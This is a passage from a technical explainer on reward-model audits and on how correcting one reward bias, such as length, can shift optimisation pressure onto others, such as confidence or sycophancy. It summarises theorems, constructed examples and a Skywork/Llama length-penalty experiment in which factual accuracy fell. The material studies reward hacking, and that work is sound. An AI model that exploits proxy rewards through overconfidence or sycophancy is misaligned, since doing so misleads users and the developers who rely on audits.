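Selection also changes the regression weight. It weakens the link between M and U, so a second audit on the chosen answers would give formatting a weight of about +0.10 instead of +0.30. The correct weight is still −0.3 because the reward in this example is a simple weighted sum. If formatting helped only disorganized answers, its true average effect would also change.

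Reinforcement learning shifts the responses in a similar way. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point. β sets the strength of this penalty, so a smaller β allows larger shifts. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the average of U in the example rises by 1.64 and that of M by 0.60, almost the same as with best-of-16.

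The frequency of a rare property can increase much more than this. A property found in 1 of 1,000 responses appears at least once in 1,000 draws with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If it raises the reward by 5 standard deviations, like the rare driver that added 2.5% to the variance, a response with the property will nearly always score highest when the draws include one. About 60% of best-of-1,000 answers would then have the property, compared with 0.1% of the audited responses.

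### Correcting one preference can change another

Once an audit has found an unwanted preference, such as a bonus for length, the developer will want to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* studies what happens next. It starts by splitting the reward into named features and a remainder:

reward = g₁ × feature 1 + g₂ × feature 2 + … + remainder

The weights come from a least-squares fit to the audited responses. The standard correction subtracts g₁ × feature 1, which leaves the other weights unchanged. The same audit then gives feature 1 a weight of zero, as it did when the developer subtracted 0.3M in the constructed example, so the correction always appears to work.

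The weights depend on the audited responses as well as on the reward model. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the reward includes a feature x plus its square. The fitted weight on x is 1.0 if x averages zero in the audited responses, but −1.4 if it averages −1.5. The correction subtracts the fitted weight, so a negative weight increases the reward for x. With the same language model, subtracting the weight of 1.0 lowers the quality of the trained model's responses, while subtracting −1.4 raises it.

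To classify the outcome of a correction, the researchers compare a language model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true reward, meaning what the developer actually wants, has changed on average. They also ask whether any other unwanted feature has changed:

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
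|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Another category, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections, such as the one for x, whose outcome depends on which responses the developer used to estimate the weight.

The definition of bias substitution covers either an increase or a decrease in a second bias, although the word "substitution" suggests that one bias grows as another shrinks. A correction that made a chatbot less wordy and less flattering but lowered the quality of its responses would count as harmful bias substitution.

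### Why the audit cannot tell the outcomes apart

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score calculated from the audited responses' features and their original and corrected rewards can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score also uses the true reward of every audited response. The theorem applies to accuracy on benchmarks such as RewardBench 2.

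The proof constructs four cases. In each, the reward is the sum of two unwanted features and quality, the true reward is quality alone, and the developer removes feature 1. In the audit, the three properties are uncorrelated. Only the starting language model differs, because feature 1 is correlated with the other two properties in different ways in its responses. With β = 1, the correction has these effects:

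| Correlation of feature 1 with feature 2 | Correlation of feature 1 with quality | Change in feature 2 | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit is identical in all four cases, so every score based on it is too. Feature 2 falls in the third case, but it would rise if the correlation were −0.5, and the proof would still work.

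The theorem requires the audited responses to differ from those of the language model before training. If they came from that model and the auditor knew β, the auditor could estimate the outcome of training without training anything, by weighting each response in proportion to e^(reward/β). The researchers note that this estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely gives.

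The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Audits do give some information about the result of training. The paper describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning. So a benchmark score is useful for choosing among reward models, but it can't guarantee that a particular correction worked.

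Scores that use only rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction usually changes the spread of the rewards, so part of its effect may come from stronger or weaker optimisation rather than from removing the unwanted feature. The researchers recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction.

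A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and every listed unwanted feature in the responses of both trained models is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The practical advice that follows is more useful. It is to use the corrected reward for best-of-n or a short training run, start from at least two different models, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

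### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

The researchers tested this on a real reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, which they used to train the small language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models at each setting. These are the averages:

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
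|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the decline. The researchers classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution because pressure moved from length to confidence and factual accuracy fell. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models favour confident answers, as earlier work found.

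The drop in accuracy is better supported than this explanation for it. Accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points (the final accuracy had a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 52%), while stated confidence rose by only 4 points. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. Some other, unmeasured property could also have changed.

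Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a length penalty could favour sycophantic responses if they are shorter. The researchers also analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt.

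Wang and colleagues had searched the same reward model for unwanted preferences, and none of the ones they found involved confidence. An audit's list of drivers may therefore omit the one that matters after a correction.

### Published corrections

The researchers also retested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using each model to choose the best of 64 answers. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length over all responses and subtracts it. On ordinary requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, it changed from +0.09 to −0.23, turning a mild preference for long answers into a stronger preference for short ones.

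In direct comparisons adjusted for length, answers chosen with this correction won between 48% and 51% of the time against answers chosen without it. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Answers chosen with the other correction, Fein and colleagues' method of removing a direction from the model's internal state, won more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models.

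Even without optimisation, an auditor who subtracted each prompt's average before calculating the correlation would have seen that the first correction had not worked.

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports enough evidence to establish that its correction succeeded. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the only evidence is the retest above. Twelve report that the trained or selected responses improved, but don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the correction's effect on those responses. None of the 30 measured confidence after training.

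The standard of proof is strict, so a correction that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. For example, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tracked two other features, length and the refusal of harmless requests. With its reward model, best-of-n refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with an uncorrected one. But response quality improved, so the correction may well have been worthwhile.

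### When the feature that changes is not on the list

The sufficient condition does not cover features that nobody tracks. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the condition shows only "no substitution within the measured panel".

In the constructed example, suppose the developer subtracts 0.3M from the reward, following the misleading audit, and trains with β = 0.5. If M and U have a correlation of 0.6 in the starting model's responses, the correction lowers the trained model's average U from 1.64 to 1.28. If the correlation is −0.6, it raises U from 2.36 to 2.72. A developer who tracks only formatting would miss both changes in U, and would record a contaminated success as a successful mitigation and a harmful substitution as an overcorrection.

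This mistake would matter less if the developer could measure the true reward perfectly. The developer could then tell whether the responses had improved, even without knowing which feature was responsible. In practice, the measure used for the true reward is itself a proxy. For example, anyone who judged the length penalty by multiple-choice accuracy and did not track confidence would have concluded that it shortened responses without making them worse.

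A reward model's scores also allow a partial check that doesn't need a name for U. The auditor can score the new responses, subtract what the weights from the audit predict, and average the remainder. The average is zero in the audit but 1.32 for the best-of-16 answers, which shows that most of the increase in reward comes from outside the vocabulary. (With real concepts, some of it could also come from named concepts that have reached values where the fitted weights no longer apply.)

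The check can still miss the effect of a correction. When U falls from 1.64 to 1.28, the average remainder stays at 1.28, because the correction removes exactly the part of U that formatting predicts.

### A worst-case bound for new texts

An auditor can assume a strength for the missing variables and calculate how bad the result could be, instead of listing what might change. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) adapt their earlier bound on the effects of language to do this in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They have correctly labeled texts from one source and unlabeled texts from another, and want to know a model's average error, or loss, on the second.

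The usual estimate gives more weight to labelled texts that resemble the new ones, and combines this with a second model that predicts the loss. It misses whatever the numerical representation of the text leaves out, as well as facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. The worst case allows for both:

worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

As in the earlier bound, σ and ν can be estimated from the data, while ρ, C_Y and C_D are assumptions about what is missing. The outcome is now the loss, and the difference between the two sources replaces the concept. The average squared weight, ν², is 1 if the sources look identical and grows as they diverge. The paper's formula uses the estimate that complete information would give, but nobody can calculate it, so the estimate from the representation has to be used instead.

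The method needs two further assumptions. Texts that are alike in every respect, including the omitted variables, must have the same expected loss in both sources. Any text that can occur in the new source must also be possible in the old one.

Lin and colleagues describe two ways to set the unknown factors. In the first, the researcher treats a richer representation as if it were complete, or hides some known features, and calculates the factors from the difference. In the second, which requires labels for the new texts, the researcher raises the product ρ × C_Y × C_D until the worst case equals the observed loss. The resulting product shows how strong the missing variables must have been.

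The second approach was applied to GPT-4.1's answers to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and to altered versions of them. Some alterations were superficial, and others required different reasoning. The usual estimate overstated performance on both kinds, particularly the second, where matching the observed performance took much stronger omitted variables. Most representations still gave a ν² close to 1 for the problems that required different reasoning, so they barely distinguished them from the originals. A ν² near 1 can therefore mean either that two collections are similar or that the representation doesn't capture how they differ.

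In three other experiments, they trained models to minimise the worst-case loss. On Amazon reviews with artificial labels, where they knew every factor's correct value, the advantage of this method over the usual adjustment grew as the missing variables became stronger. With real labels, they had to choose the product. Performance was best with a product of about 0.8 for predicting the emotional tone of sentences and about 0.06 for detecting hate speech, and larger values eventually made it worse.

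None of these experiments involved a reward model. To apply the bound to one, the auditor would treat the audited responses as the old source and the trained model's responses as the new one. The auditor doesn't need to bound the reward, since they can score the new responses directly. Human ratings are the natural label to use because they are expensive to collect and are what the developer ultimately cares about.

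Suppose people's ratings equal the reward in the constructed example, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 has produced the new responses. An auditor who represents responses only by their formatting would estimate that ratings rise by 0.18, when they actually rise by 1.46. The auditor's ν² of 1.43 looks reassuring, but it would be 18.5 with U included. The bound would include the correct figure only if the auditor assumed a product of at least 1.34, and nothing in the audited ratings suggests that value.

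An auditor with access to both language models can do better by weighting each response by the trained model's probability of producing it divided by the starting model's. This ratio is the correct weight for the whole text, so no missing property of the text can distort it. For best-of-n, the weight is simpler: n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score below the given answer. Human ratings of the starting model's answers, weighted this way, estimate the average rating of the answers best-of-n selects, without any assumption about U.

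The limit is then the amount of data. The average squared weight for best-of-n is n² / (2n − 1). For best-of-16 this is about 8.3, so 1,000 rated answers give roughly as much information as 120 ratings of chosen answers would. For best-of-1,000 the average squared weight is about 500, and the same 1,000 ratings give only about as much information as two ratings of chosen answers.
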